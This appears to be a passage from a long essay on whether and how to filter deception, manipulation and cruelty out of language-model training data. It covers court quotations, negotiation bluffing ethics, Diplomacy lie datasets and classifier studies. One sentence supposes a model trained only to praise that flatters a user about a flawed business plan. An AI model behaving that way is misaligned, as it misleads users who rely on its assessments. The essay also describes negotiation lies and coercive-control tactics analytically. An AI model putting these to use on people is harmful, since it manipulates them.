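Judges, historians and reporters also reproduce what wrongdoers said. Nguyen quotes a recorded call in which Holmes told investors that Theranos had been doing "a lot of work for special operations command". General James Mattis testified that the military never put the device into the field. A reader couldn't detect the deception from Holmes's words alone, because an honest executive could have used the same ones.

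A source filter would keep those words because a federal judge wrote the document that quotes them, and it would keep the Kyiv notice because a Holocaust memorial published it. In both cases, as with Harlan's lie in the novel, the developer would be right about the author but would have learned very little about the quotation.

Context is a better safeguard here than in stories such as the *Nibelungenlied*, where the punishment comes long after the lie. Nguyen calls the claims "half-truths and outright lies" on the second page of her opinion, before she describes any of them in detail, and a newspaper usually names the crime in the headline. The judgment is therefore often in a model's context before it predicts Holmes's words. Henderson and colleagues warned that context doesn't help when a quotation fills most of the text a model can take in at once, and some models of the time could take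 in only 512 tokens. Newer models can take in far more, so a short quotation is less of a problem, but an archive may publish an order on its own page with no commentary.

Offensive language in recent American court opinions is also mostly quoted. Professional rules forbid judges and lawyers to use racist epithets, but a judge in a discrimination case may have to quote what a supervisor called an employee. In older opinions, the court's own words can be worse. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court held that a free Black descendant of enslaved Africans was not a citizen. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), by contrast, it quoted a law that made interracial marriage a crime in order to strike that law down.

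Henderson and colleagues ran one sentence from *Loving* and one from *Dred Scott* through four toxicity classifiers, and all four scored the *Loving* sentence higher. They warned that filtering whole documents this way could delete *Loving* and keep *Dred Scott*. The test is only an illustration, since it used two sentences and classifiers from 2022 or earlier. But filtering by source could not separate the two decisions either, because they come from the same court.

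## Advice on negotiation, security and protection from abuse

A writer of advice states a deceptive method in a form that readers can use on other people, while a judge who upholds a fraud conviction only has to describe what one company told its investors. *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier* (Dees and Cramton, 1991) begins with a folktale in which Brer Fox has caught Brer Rabbit and means to eat him. Brer Rabbit says he doesn't mind, as long as the fox doesn't throw him into the briar patch. He wails about it so much that the fox throws him in, and he escapes. The tale describes what a rabbit said to a fox, but a negotiation handbook would turn the trick into a rule that you should hide which outcome you prefer, which readers could apply to houses, salaries and lawsuits.

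A handbook explains manipulation techniques directly and in general terms, whereas a reader of *Othello* has to infer Iago's technique from a scene about one victim. Most people who write such advice have respectable aims, such as getting a client a fair price or stopping employees from giving their passwords to strangers, so a filter based on the writer's intent would remove little of it.

### What a lawyer may say about price

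Some advice on bargaining even has official approval. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which American states adapt for their own lawyers, forbids a lawyer acting for a client to knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. The comments on the rule then narrow what counts as a material fact. Comment 2, as it appears in Washington Courts' *RPC 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (1985), appeals to the accepted conventions of negotiation. Under these, some statements "ordinarily are not taken as statements of material fact", and the comment lists three subjects:

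- the price or value that someone puts on what is being negotiated
- what settlement a party intends to accept
- the existence of an undisclosed principal, meaning a person for whom somebody is secretly negotiating, unless hiding that person would be fraud

In an example from Dees and Cramton, a man hurt in an accident tells his lawyer to get as much as she can but says he will accept anything over $50,000. The other side opens with $65,000. She replies that she doubts he would settle for that and that she hesitates to bring him any offer under $75,000. The comment ordinarily allows her reply, but exaggerating his injuries to get the same money would break the rule.

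The exemption is narrow. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) describes an ethics opinion in which a lawyer misstates a cost that is actually $20 per employee, which the committee treats as a false statement of material fact. State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* gives another example, a lawyer who claims to have evidence that does not exist. Indisputably's *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* argues that the word "ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions even on price. People who are not lawyers also have some freedom. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Is It Legal to Lie in Negotiations?*, American law imposes no general duty of good faith on people negotiating a commercial agreement, although their lies can still amount to fraud.

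The reason for the exemption in the Texas version of the comment, reproduced in Legal Ethics Texas' *Ethics Question of the Month July 2020* (2020), is that listeners may take stated settlement figures "merely as negotiating positions". Dees and Cramton don't find this kind of answer satisfying. What the injured man would accept is a fact that the other side has no way to find out and that would change how it bargains. By the law's usual tests, that ought to make the fact material. They point out that a lie about termites misleads a buyer about what the house is worth to anyone, and such lies can wipe out everything the two sides could gain by trading. A lie about the seller's lowest price typically wastes only part of that gain. This explains why people mind it less, but Dees and Cramton don't see it as a reason to call the lie harmless.

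### A hidden price and a false one

Suppose a plumber is selling a van. His reservation price, the least he will accept, is $8,000. A florist would pay up to $10,000, so any price in between leaves both better off. He asks for $9,600 and she offers $8,400.

The buyer asks the seller for his lowest price. If he says he would rather not tell her and suggests meeting halfway, they agree on $9,000. If he says he can't go below $9,000, she believes him and pays $9,000. Either way, he gets $1,000 more than his minimum and she pays $1,000 less than her maximum. The receipt would be the same in both cases, but he deceives her only in the second, because he would have accepted $8,000.

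The lie does more harm if the florist can pay no more than $8,700. The two could still agree on any price from $8,000 to $8,700. If the plumber has kept his minimum to himself, she may offer $8,600 and he may accept. If he has told her it is $9,000, she has good reason to leave, and they lose a deal worth $700 between them. He can call her back and lower his price, but then she knows she can't trust what he says. Dees and Cramton count lost deals among the harms of such lies, along with delay and damaged trust.

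As with Holmes's call to investors, a reader could not detect the lie from the words alone. The plumber's minimum would appear in a textbook exercise but not in real messages about a van.

### White, Carr and their critics

The law professor James J. White defended this kind of deception in 1980. Slaw's *The Myth of the Honest Negotiator* recounts his premise that a negotiator must be fair and truthful but must also mislead his opponent. White called misleading the other side about one's true settling point "the essence of negotiation". *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation* (Cramton and Dees, 1993) cites his view that successful negotiators are those who can mislead others without being misled. If he was right, a rule requiring complete candour would stop lawyers from doing much of what clients hire them to do.

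White's claim groups hiding a price with lying about it, but the plumber got his $9,000 without lying. So this kind of bargaining may require concealment but not false statements, though they are common in it. The law professor Carrie Menkel-Meadow objects to this whole view of negotiation. She describes negotiation as an ethical choice that treats the other party as an end, in the philosopher Immanuel Kant's sense, and often looks for a gain that both can share. If the plumber needs the van until June and the florist has no use for it before July, both benefit from saying so.

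Dees and Cramton offer a partial excuse for bluffing, which they say they heard from executives and lawyers. On this view, people owe each other honesty partly because they can trust each other to return it. Nobody can check a stranger's reservation price, so a negotiator who reveals hers has no assurance that the other side will do the same, and her obligation to be honest is weaker. Dees and Cramton think the view deserves a hearing but say they have concerns about it.

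Albert Carr had made a much broader claim in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968. In the extracts in University of Arkansas' *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he compares business to poker, where it is "right and proper to bluff a friend" and bluffing doesn't reflect on the player's morals. Reilly (2008), in *Was Machiavelli Right?*, quotes Carr's definition of bluffing, which covers the conscious misstatements, exaggeration and concealment of relevant facts that executives use on customers, unions and government officials. Carr also thought that anyone who refused to bluff would be at a serious disadvantage, according to the outline in College of Charleston's *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*.

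The comparison with poker suits the plumber's minimum price fairly well, since only he knows it, just as only a poker player knows his own hand. It suits Carr's other examples badly. For example, a customer who asks whether a product is safe has not agreed to play a game.

Sherwood (2021), in *A Lie Is a Lie*, replies at length to Carr and to later writers who defend bluffing on narrower grounds. In his example, a salesman, Zach, tells a regular customer, Abe, that other customers are very interested in a new machine and that his boss forbids discounts. In fact, nobody else has asked about it, and Zach's boss would almost give the machine away. Abe ends up with 20% off.

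Defenders say that Abe, like a poker player, has tacitly agreed that either side may lie. Sherwood answers that if the agreement were real, stating it openly should make no difference. But if Zach began by warning Abe that the other customers might be imaginary, mentioning them would do Zach little good. Sherwood also denies that everyone in a negotiation has agreed to this. He rejects four other defences, which appeal to self-defence, the greater good, the duty to an employer or client, and practicality.

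The philosopher Alan Strudler offers a different defence, that a false price can work as a signal. When one experienced dealer tells another that he can't go below $9,000, both may understand that he would like about $9,000. *Deception and Mutual Trust* (1995) replies that this is a code, and that a speaker who expects the listener to decode the number isn't trying to mislead him, so he isn't deceiving anyone. The reply seems right, but it means the same sentence is a lie when told to a novice who doesn't know the code.

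The surveys and experiments that Sherwood collects show that many people excuse lies in bargaining. British consumers in one study rated lying about one's finances while negotiating for a new car as less wrong than falsely telling a waiter that the soup was cold. In a simulated negotiation, 96 business students played a truck maker that knew it would need a part for only three years. When the supplier asked directly how long the contract would last, 2% told the truth, 43% concealed it and 55% lied. The students had little at stake, so the figures are better evidence of what they thought acceptable than of how people negotiate real contracts. But their lie concerned what the contract was worth to the supplier, which Comment 2 does not excuse. Evidently, some people who learn that they may bluff about price also lie about other things.

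A developer deciding whether to keep a bargaining manual therefore has to take a side in this dispute. If Carr is right, the manual is like a guide to poker, but on Sherwood's view parts of it tell people to lie. Sherwood has the better case when one party doesn't know the conventions, as with someone buying a first car, and a weaker one between two experienced lawyers, but people in both situations buy the manual.

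### Lies that belong to a role

The consent that Carr imagined does exist in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each control a European country and try to capture 18 of 34 supply centres. They negotiate privately in pairs, then reveal their orders all at once. For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov and colleagues collected 12 games in which players labelled their own messages as truthful or lies. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) count 842 lies among the 17,289 messages, just under 5%. They classed 286 of these as deceptive moves, meaning false proposals or promises about what an army or fleet will do. Much smaller groups involved feigned loyalty, false excuses and withheld information.

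The lies look like ordinary planning. The player for Russia labelled one of his messages to Turkey a lie. In it, he says he will move an army from Ukraine to Galicia and asks for support there. Turkey replies that he doesn't mind.

Recipients rarely notice the lies. In 24 later games that included the Diplomacy program CICERO, the human players told one another 45 lies. They suspected 162 of one another's messages and were right about five, according to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). When Wongkamjan and colleagues asked a small language model to judge messages from the earlier games, it was too suspicious and called nearly half of them deceptive.

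Unlike the novelist who wrote Harlan's lie, a Diplomacy player who lies is deceiving the person who reads the message. Checking the players' characters still would not help a developer, because otherwise honest people lie in this game, though most of what they say in it is true. Deleting all 12 games would remove about 20 other messages for every lie.

Some jobs also call for deception. Reilly quotes Menkel-Meadow's list, which includes doctors who deceive to protect a patient's health or privacy, police officers and journalists who deceive to get at the truth, and officials who deceive to protect national security. The list also includes politicians who lie to get elected, a reminder that people can claim a role as an excuse. Suspects and voters, unlike Diplomacy players, haven't agreed to rules that allow deception.

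### Tact and white lies

The mildest lies are the ones people tell to be kind. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (2019) distinguishes four types by who gains and who loses:

| Lie | Teller | Listener |
|---|---|---|
| Black lie | Gains | Loses |
| Spiteful lie | Loses | Loses |
| Altruistic white lie | Loses | Gains |
| Pareto white lie | Gains | Gains |

Sherwood leaves white lies out of his argument because he counts a statement as a lie only if the speaker means both to deceive the listener and to put him at a disadvantage. But deception doesn't require harm, so a guest who praises a dinner he disliked is still deceiving the cook.

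Advice on manners often recommends something short of this. For example, a guest can thank the cook for his trouble and say nothing about the fish. This is concealment, like the plumber declining to name his minimum, and few people would want a developer to remove such text from training data.

Whether a white lie is harmless depends partly on when someone tells it. Telling a friend after a bad speech that it went well sends her home happy, but telling her the night before that it's ready takes away her chance to fix it. A model that learned only to praise would do the same to a user who showed it a bad business plan before investing in it.

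### When advice on persuasion becomes advice on manipulation

Sales manuals and guides to asking for a raise teach people how to change somebody's mind, which is usually fine. A practical test is whether the method would still work if the other person knew about it. A seller can openly find out what a buyer needs and offer it, but Zach's imaginary customers would stop working if the other person knew he had made them up. Sherwood applies a similar standard of openness, used by philosophers since Kant, to tacit consent.

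The test often can't determine whether general advice is manipulative. A manual may tell readers to mention that an offer ends on Friday, which is useful to the buyer if true and a lie if not. A careful author adds that the deadline must be real, but many readers would assume this anyway, and some would ignore it.

The test also misses pressure, as does the trickery account of manipulation. A landlord might tell a woman with a newborn and nowhere to stay that she must sign tonight, at double the rent. He hides nothing from her, so the objection to his demand depends on her situation as well as his words. Dees and Cramton observe that people become indignant about hard bargaining when one party is at a serious disadvantage or the two have a special bond of trust.

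The difference between persuasion and manipulation depends largely on who the other person is, which general advice leaves out. "Let them know you are prepared to walk away" is sound advice for an employee facing a large company, but a bullying husband does the same thing when he threatens to leave. A filter can't determine from the sentence alone who will use the advice or on whom.

### Keeping the warning and dropping the technique

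Some writers describe these methods to protect people from them. Reilly thinks the rules on lying in negotiation will probably never get stricter, and that a stricter rule would be hard to enforce. So he explains what negotiators lie about and why, then advises readers on how to avoid being exploited. This teaches one part of the skill White describes, which is how to avoid being misled.

Warnings about fraud follow the same plan. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that scammers get people to hand over money or sensitive information by exploiting trust and making offers that are too good to be true. A warning about phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a trusted sender, often shows a sample message and points out what should arouse suspicion. Some companies also send their staff harmless imitations, which have to look real, to see who responds. A consumer fraud alert similarly describes the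 caller's story and what he asks for at the end.

An obvious rule for such text is to keep the warning and drop the technique. This works well for a bank's alert about callers who pretend to be its fraud department. The customer needs to know that the bank will never ask her to move her money to keep it safe, and that if anyone does, she should hang up and ring the number on her card. Because this advice protects her whatever the caller says, a developer could cut the caller's script and any explanation of how he makes the call look genuine, and she would be almost as safe. She would still learn that fraudsters pretend to be banks, but that doesn't help a fraudster.

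The rule fails on a guide for victims of coercive control, a pattern of behaviour by which one person dominates a partner or relative. It can't be identified from any single request. A controlling husband may offer to manage the money because his wife finds it stressful, like to know that she got home, and think one of her friends is a bad influence, but many kind husbands do the same. The guide has to explain how these behaviours work together and what happens when she says no. She may have to account for every purchase, dread being ten minutes late, or have given up the friend to avoid a quarrel.

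Without that description, the guide would be left with a statement that controlling behaviour is abuse and a number to call. A woman who believed her husband was only protective could agree with all of it and never call. The rule does work for some details. A woman warned that an abuser may be tracking her phone needs to know the signs and where to get help safely, but she doesn't need instructions for setting up the tracking.

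The rule works for the bank's alert because committing the fraud takes much more knowledge than refusing the request. Controlling a partner takes mostly words and persistence, so a description clear enough to help someone recognise it also contains most of what there is to know about doing it. An abuser probably learns little from that description because he is already doing it, but his partner may be reading about it for the first time.

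A model trained only on the shortened guide could still tell a user that coercive control is wrong, but it might well miss signs of it when she asks for help with a household budget and mentions that her husband wants a photograph of every receipt.

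## What classifiers recognise and what they miss

No developer can read a whole corpus to find deception, manipulation and cruelty, so software has to do most of the searching. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful.

### How a content filter works

To build a filter, developers define what they want to remove. People then read sample texts and label each one harmful or harmless. The developers train a classifier to give scores that fit these labels, and choose a threshold above which the filter removes a text. With a large language model, they can put the definition in a prompt instead of training a classifier.

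Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose a developer tests a filter on 1,000 passages, 100 of which are harmful:

| Threshold | Passages flagged | Harmful ones among them | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 240 | 90 | 90% | 38% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 | 75% | 75% | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 45 | 45% | 90% | 0.60 |

Recall is the share of harmful passages that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged passages that are harmful. At a threshold of 0.3, the filter catches 90 of the 100 harmful passages, but 150 of the 240 passages it flags are harmless. At 0.8, nearly every passage it flags is harmful, but it misses more than half of the harmful passages.

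The last column is the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect filter has an F1 of 1, and F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A filter that flagged all 1,000 passages would have perfect recall but a precision of 10%, which gives an F1 of 0.18. F1 weights precision and recall equally, though a developer may care much more about one than the other.

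In all of these measures, a text is "harmful" if the people who labelled the test thought it was. Relying on their judgment makes little difference when a text describes a stabbing but a lot when it only hints at harm.

### Explicit violence

Classifiers do well on physical violence. In *Automating Violence Detection and Categorization from Ancient Texts*, Abdelhalim and Regneri (2025) used English translations of Plutarch's biographies. Historians had already picked out the violent passages for a database, including Alexander the Great's killing of his officer Cleitus with a spear. Abdelhalim and Regneri treated the surrounding text as non-violent and set aside 500 passages for testing, of which 129 were violent.

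Without training on this task, BERT, an older and fairly small language model, flagged nearly everything and had an F1 of 0.40. Training on the remaining passages raised its F1 to 0.83. An OpenAI model then wrote three paraphrases of each training passage, which gave BERT four times as many examples. Its recall rose from 0.78 to 0.99 while its precision stayed at about 0.87, for an F1 of 0.93. GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose model given only a prompt, had an F1 of 0.71.

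The test was fairly easy because the training and test passages came from the same 13 books by one author. The historians may also have overlooked some violent passages, in which case the test would count correct flags as mistakes.

Fan fiction, which amateurs write about characters from existing books, films and comics, is harder to classify. Writers on the website Archive of Our Own can label a story as containing graphic violence. In *Trigger Warnings*, Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022) used these labels as the correct answers for a classifier to predict. F1 scores were only 0.585 to 0.798, even though they chose stories whose other tags also clearly indicated violence or its absence.

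Length was part of the difficulty, because half of the stories had more than about 2,100 tokens and BERT could process only 512. A simpler method that counted words and pairs of words in the whole story did at least as well as BERT in every comparison, so a classifier can detect a good deal of graphic violence from vocabulary alone.

The mix of stories also affected precision. On the smaller of two collections, the word-counting method had a precision of 0.77 with three non-violent stories for every two violent ones. This fell to 0.62 with four non-violent stories for every violent one. A larger share of harmless text gives a filter more chances to flag something wrongly, so a balanced test can overstate the filter's precision on a corpus where violence is rare.

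Recognising violence is also easier than recognising cruelty, which depends on indifference or pleasure. A soldier may kill without being cruel, and a clerk may be cruel in calmly telling a dying man to come back on Monday with the right form. Abdelhalim and Regneri did train models to sort violent passages by motive, and the models reached an average F1 of 0.86 across 12 motives. They did best on common motives such as tactics and politics, and worse on rarer ones such as emotion.

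### Manipulation

Even collecting examples of manipulation is difficult. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MentalManip*, looked for them in the dialogue of 617 film scripts. They used GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, to flag manipulative conversations, and checked 1,378 of those it flagged. They judged only 464 of these to be manipulative, a precision of 34%.

GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, so we can infer little from that figure about what a filter could do today. But people also disagreed with each other. Wang and colleagues had three students judge each of 4,000 dialogues, and all three gave the same answer on only 2,915 of them. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the students' agreement was 0.596.

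The definition they used probably contributed to this. It covers any use of language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit, which, taken literally, includes a cheerful answer in a job interview.

Wang and colleagues also converted each dialogue into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. On a plot of these embeddings, the manipulative and harmless dialogues were thoroughly mixed. The plot reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, so a classifier might still be able to separate them, but it would have to use something other than general subject matter. Emotion didn't separate them either, since joy and anger were the most common emotions in both groups.

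Later work uses unscripted conversation instead of film scripts. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) uses 220 group conversations from *Survivor*, a reality show whose contestants scheme to get each other voted out. Five students labelled the conversations, and their agreement was lower still, at 0.429. The students found anger and shaming fairly easy to spot, but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. This makes sense, because an innocent contestant and a guilty one can deny a plot in the same words.

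Khanna and colleagues then asked models to name the techniques in each conversation, which is harder than detecting whether there is any manipulation. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.16 with a simple prompt and 0.37 with one that made it list how people behaved, including any mismatch between their words and actions, before inferring their intentions. The improvement is uncertain because the precision and recall reported with the 0.37 are 0.31 and 0.20, and an F1 can't be higher than both unless Khanna and colleagues averaged the figures in different ways.

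Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, built a larger collection, ReaMent, from automatic transcripts of web videos. Because manipulation is rare in ordinary conversation, labelling dialogues at random would have wasted most of the effort. Instead, they searched 102,000 dialogues for likely candidates, using a language model and a list of typical phrases. They added some dialogues that neither method had flagged, and people labelled the resulting 9,401. They then discarded annotations they considered poor and kept 5,000 dialogues, which may have removed some of the hardest cases as well as careless answers.

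They also noticed that language models explain a manipulative dialogue better than a harmless one. For a harmless dialogue, a model can do little more than list what isn't there, such as blame-shifting or emotional appeals, which gives another model little to learn from. So they trained a smaller model to criticise wrong explanations as well as produce right ones, and to answer only yes or no in the last stage. They report that these and other changes made it 14% more accurate than the best alternative they tested.

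### Harmless sentences in a manipulative conversation

Many filters score text in small pieces and judge a document by its worst piece. This works for threats and slurs, because one sentence is enough to make the document harmful, but it misses harm that comes from how the sentences fit together.

Suppose a man offers to deal with the landlord because his flatmate looks tired. Two days later he says that the landlord would prefer to speak to just one of them. At the weekend he says that the landlord has been complaining about her, but that he has smoothed things over. Then he asks her to pay his half of the rent this month, citing everything he has done for her.

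A classifier that scores these remarks separately will probably give each a low score, since a kind flatmate might make any of them. The highest of the four scores will then be low, and so will the average. To detect that the man has cut her off from the landlord, invented a complaint and then asked to be paid for solving it, a filter has to connect the remarks. Iago's polite hints to Othello would get past a sentence-level filter for the same reason.

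Gao and colleagues make this point about manipulation in general, which they say emerges through gradual pressure and small shifts in framing over several turns. They consider toxicity detection methods unsuitable for detecting manipulation because those methods look for rude or hateful utterances.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* tested this kind of piecemeal scoring on web pages. It split each page into 500-character pieces, ran them through Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, and kept the highest score. This caught 51% of the pages that experts had labelled toxic. GPT-4o, given the whole page and a detailed prompt, caught 79% and was slightly more precise. Perspective was designed to detect fewer kinds of harm, so splitting the pages can't explain the whole difference.

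Detecting manipulation therefore requires scoring the whole conversation, but even that may not be enough. In the example, nothing in the conversation shows whether the landlord really complained. If he did, the man may just be a helpful flatmate who is short of money.

### Quoting a lie to refute it

A filter can also remove text that repeats something harmful in order to oppose it. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes that vaccines are a plot to alter people's DNA is using those words, while someone who calls "the plot to alter DNA" a myth is only mentioning them.

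Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested models on counterspeech, meaning replies to hate speech or misinformation. Each reply was paired with the statement it answered, and the two often shared a phrase. When asked whether a text used or mentioned the harmful language, GPT-4 misclassified as uses 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation.

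They then asked models directly whether each text was hateful or misinformation. GPT-4 did better on this, wrongly flagging about 9% of the replies to hate speech and 10% of the replies to misinformation. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech, and an older fake-news classifier wrongly flagged 98% of the replies to misinformation. GPT-4 was more than three times as likely to flag a reply wrongly if it had also mistaken that reply for a use rather than a mention.

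The errors were not spread evenly:

- GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of the replies that defended Jewish people but only 1% of those that defended women.
- It wrongly flagged 25% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks, compared with 10% of those without. Gligorić and colleagues had expected this, because people tend to quote the most extreme language word for word.
- It did better when the reply condemned the claim in strong terms such as "fake" or "lying", and worse when the reply politely explained how a vaccine works.

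A better prompt removed many of these errors. Gligorić and colleagues explained the difference between use and mention, told GPT-4 that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, gave it some examples and asked it to reason step by step. Wrong flags on replies to hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, and on replies to misinformation from 10.2% to 4.2%. The share of real hate speech that GPT-4 caught fell only slightly, from 80% to 78%. They tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer models may need less help.

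This would make a filter fairer to people who argue against lies and to judges and historians who quote them. But people could abuse it, as Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge, by spreading a claim while pretending to criticise it.

But even when a filter recognises a mention, the developer must still decide whether to train on it. A filter that never confused use with mention would keep Harlan's lie about the money, and a developer worried about depicted conduct would need to know what the model might learn from it.

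### Word lists and the people they remove

The simplest filters check text against a list of words without judging its meaning. The best-known example is the filter used for C4, a large collection of web text that Google made to train its T5 models. It removed text containing words from a public list of obscene terms. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that Dodge and colleagues examined C4 in 2021 and found that filtering was associated with a loss of terms for groups that face discrimination.

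Stranisci and Hardmeier then compared seven filters of the kinds they had found in their survey of technical reports. They took five samples of English web pages from a 2024 crawl and picked out the mentions of people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database, an average of about 128,000 mentions per sample. They sorted the people by gender and by whether their origin was Western or post-colonial. The post-colonial group includes minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

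| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
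| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The C4 word list removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of men. The words it matched most often were mainly sexual, such as "porn" and "nude". Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, though it was not one of the most common among all Western women in the sample. So part of the gap comes from removing pornography, which many developers would want to do anyway. The figures count mentions of people, so they don't show whose writing was removed.

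Some matches were plainly mistakes. The HateBase list is supposed to find hate speech, but "married to" was among its five most frequent matches.

The toxicity classifiers didn't agree with each other either. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. The two similarity filters, which are meant to select good writing, removed far more text but were poor at removing harmful text. The one based on Wikipedia dropped about 15% of all sentences, many of them harmless, but kept roughly nine in ten of those the other filters flagged.

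### Text about harm and text that does harm

*Towards Safer Pretraining* tries to avoid such mistakes by sorting web pages into three groups. Safe pages have nothing to do with the harms on the paper's list. Topical pages discuss a harm without promoting it, like a news report on a riot or an introduction to ethical hacking. Toxic pages promote the harm or help people do it, like a guide to buying drugs on the dark web.

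They applied this to hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. One of their toxic examples is a page about how to vomit quickly and quietly, which a filter based on source would have been unlikely to catch because the page came from a website about soundproofing.

GPT-4o then sorted a million pages from each of three collections. Common Crawl is a mostly unfiltered copy of much of the web, while C4 and FineWeb are filtered collections for training models.

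| Collection | Toxic pages | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

In C4 and FineWeb, both filtered from Common Crawl, pages that discuss a harm outnumber pages that promote one, by more than three to one in C4. A filter that removed everything on a sensitive topic would therefore mostly remove news, health advice and legal information. C4 and FineWeb contain a higher proportion of this material than Common Crawl, partly because their quality filters drop shopping sites.

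The word list seems to have reduced toxic sexual content, as expected. Such pages made up 2.2% of Common Crawl but 0.5% of C4. Hate and violence showed no such drop (0.2% and 0.3%). C4's other filters also changed the mix of pages, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the list.

All of these shares depend on GPT-4o's judgement. On 491 pages that two experts had also labelled, its precision for toxic pages was 0.87 and its recall 0.79. For hate and violence they were only 0.73 and 0.61, which the paper attributes to pages that report what someone said or did. The classifier is therefore still weak on journalism, which it was designed to protect.

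The five categories also omit much of what this kind of filtering would aim to remove. A guide to financial fraud counts as toxic under illegal activities, but no category covers lying to a friend or manipulating a partner. The shares therefore don't show how much deception or cruelty the web contains.

### What better models could fix

Some of these errors come from limits that newer models no longer have, such as having to judge a whole story or conversation from its first few hundred words. Better instructions already prevent many confusions between use and mention, and training on suitable examples made a large difference with Plutarch. Today's best models would very likely improve on most of the scores here, but running them over a whole corpus would cost far more than checking a word list.

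Other errors come from facts that aren't in the text. A stronger model may notice that a *Survivor* contestant contradicts what he said earlier, but it can't check whether he was really asleep when the others made their plan. The plumber's lowest price and Zach's imaginary customers pose the same problem. At best, a model can give a sensible probability, and the developer still has to decide what to do with a conversation that has a 40% chance of being manipulative.

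Disagreement between annotators is harder to interpret. The two experts who labelled web pages for *Towards Safer Pretraining* scored 0.77 on a similar scale of agreement, well above the students who judged manipulation, but they were different people doing a different task, so the gap is only suggestive. Some of the students' disagreement was probably carelessness or inexperience, which clearer guidelines and a better model could reduce. The rest may come from different ideas of what manipulation is. Researchers usually take a majority vote, which hides this kind of disagreement. After a two-to-one vote, the classifier is trained to treat the third student's answer as wrong.

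A more accurate model cannot settle disagreements about what people ought to object to. One annotator thinks a teenager who nags for a phone is manipulating his parents, while another thinks this is normal teenage behaviour. *Towards Safer Pretraining* gives a Reddit post that swears about conservatives as an example of toxic ideological harm, but another developer might call it ordinary political rudeness.

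Even the rule that reports of violence should stay in the training data depends on what the developer wants. It suits a developer who wants a model that can describe what happened in the camps in German South West Africa, but not one who wants a model that was never trained on descriptions of torture. The two would disagree about which reports to delete even if a classifier labelled every report correctly.

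## How much text would have to be cut

Suppose a developer has decided what counts as harmful and wants to remove every instance of deception, manipulation or cruelty, including those that a text only depicts. How much other text is lost depends on whether the developer removes text by author, by document, by passage of about 500 words or by single token.

How much text would have to be cut depends on how common harmful passages are. *Towards Safer Pretraining* counted toxic web pages, but its categories leave out most lying and manipulation, so the rates of harm and of filter errors in the calculations below are illustrative. The calculations usually assume that 2% of passages are harmful. At that rate, a 100,000-word novel would have four harmful passages, which is probably too few for a novel with a villain.

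### Removing authors

Each author adds harmful passages to a corpus in proportion to how much they write and how often it is harmful. If author a wrote a share s_a of the text, and a fraction r_a of that author's passages are harmful, the harmful share of the whole corpus is

H = Σ s_a r_a

As an illustration, suppose hostile authors wrote 1% of the text and half of their passages are harmful, while everyone else wrote the other 99% at a rate of 2%:

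H = (0.01 × 0.50) + (0.99 × 0.02) = 0.0050 + 0.0198 = 0.0248

If a developer identified every hostile author and deleted all their work, this would remove the harmful passages they wrote (0.0050 of all passages) but leave those written by everyone else (0.0198), which make up 80% of the harmful passages. A passage by a hostile author is 25 times as likely to be harmful, but the other authors wrote 99 times as much. Even if every passage by a hostile author were harmful, removing them all would leave 66% of the harmful passages.

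The rate for ordinary authors matters more. A supporter of source filtering can argue that 2% is far too high for them, because most people seldom lie to or abuse anyone, while a few do so constantly.

### How concentrated lying and abuse are

Good evidence supports this view of lying. For *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (2010), Serota, Levine and Boster surveyed 1,000 American adults online. They defined a lie as any intentional attempt to mislead someone, and asked people how many they had told in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, but 60% of respondents reported none. Half of all the reported lies came from 5.3% of respondents, and nearly 23% came from the top 1%.

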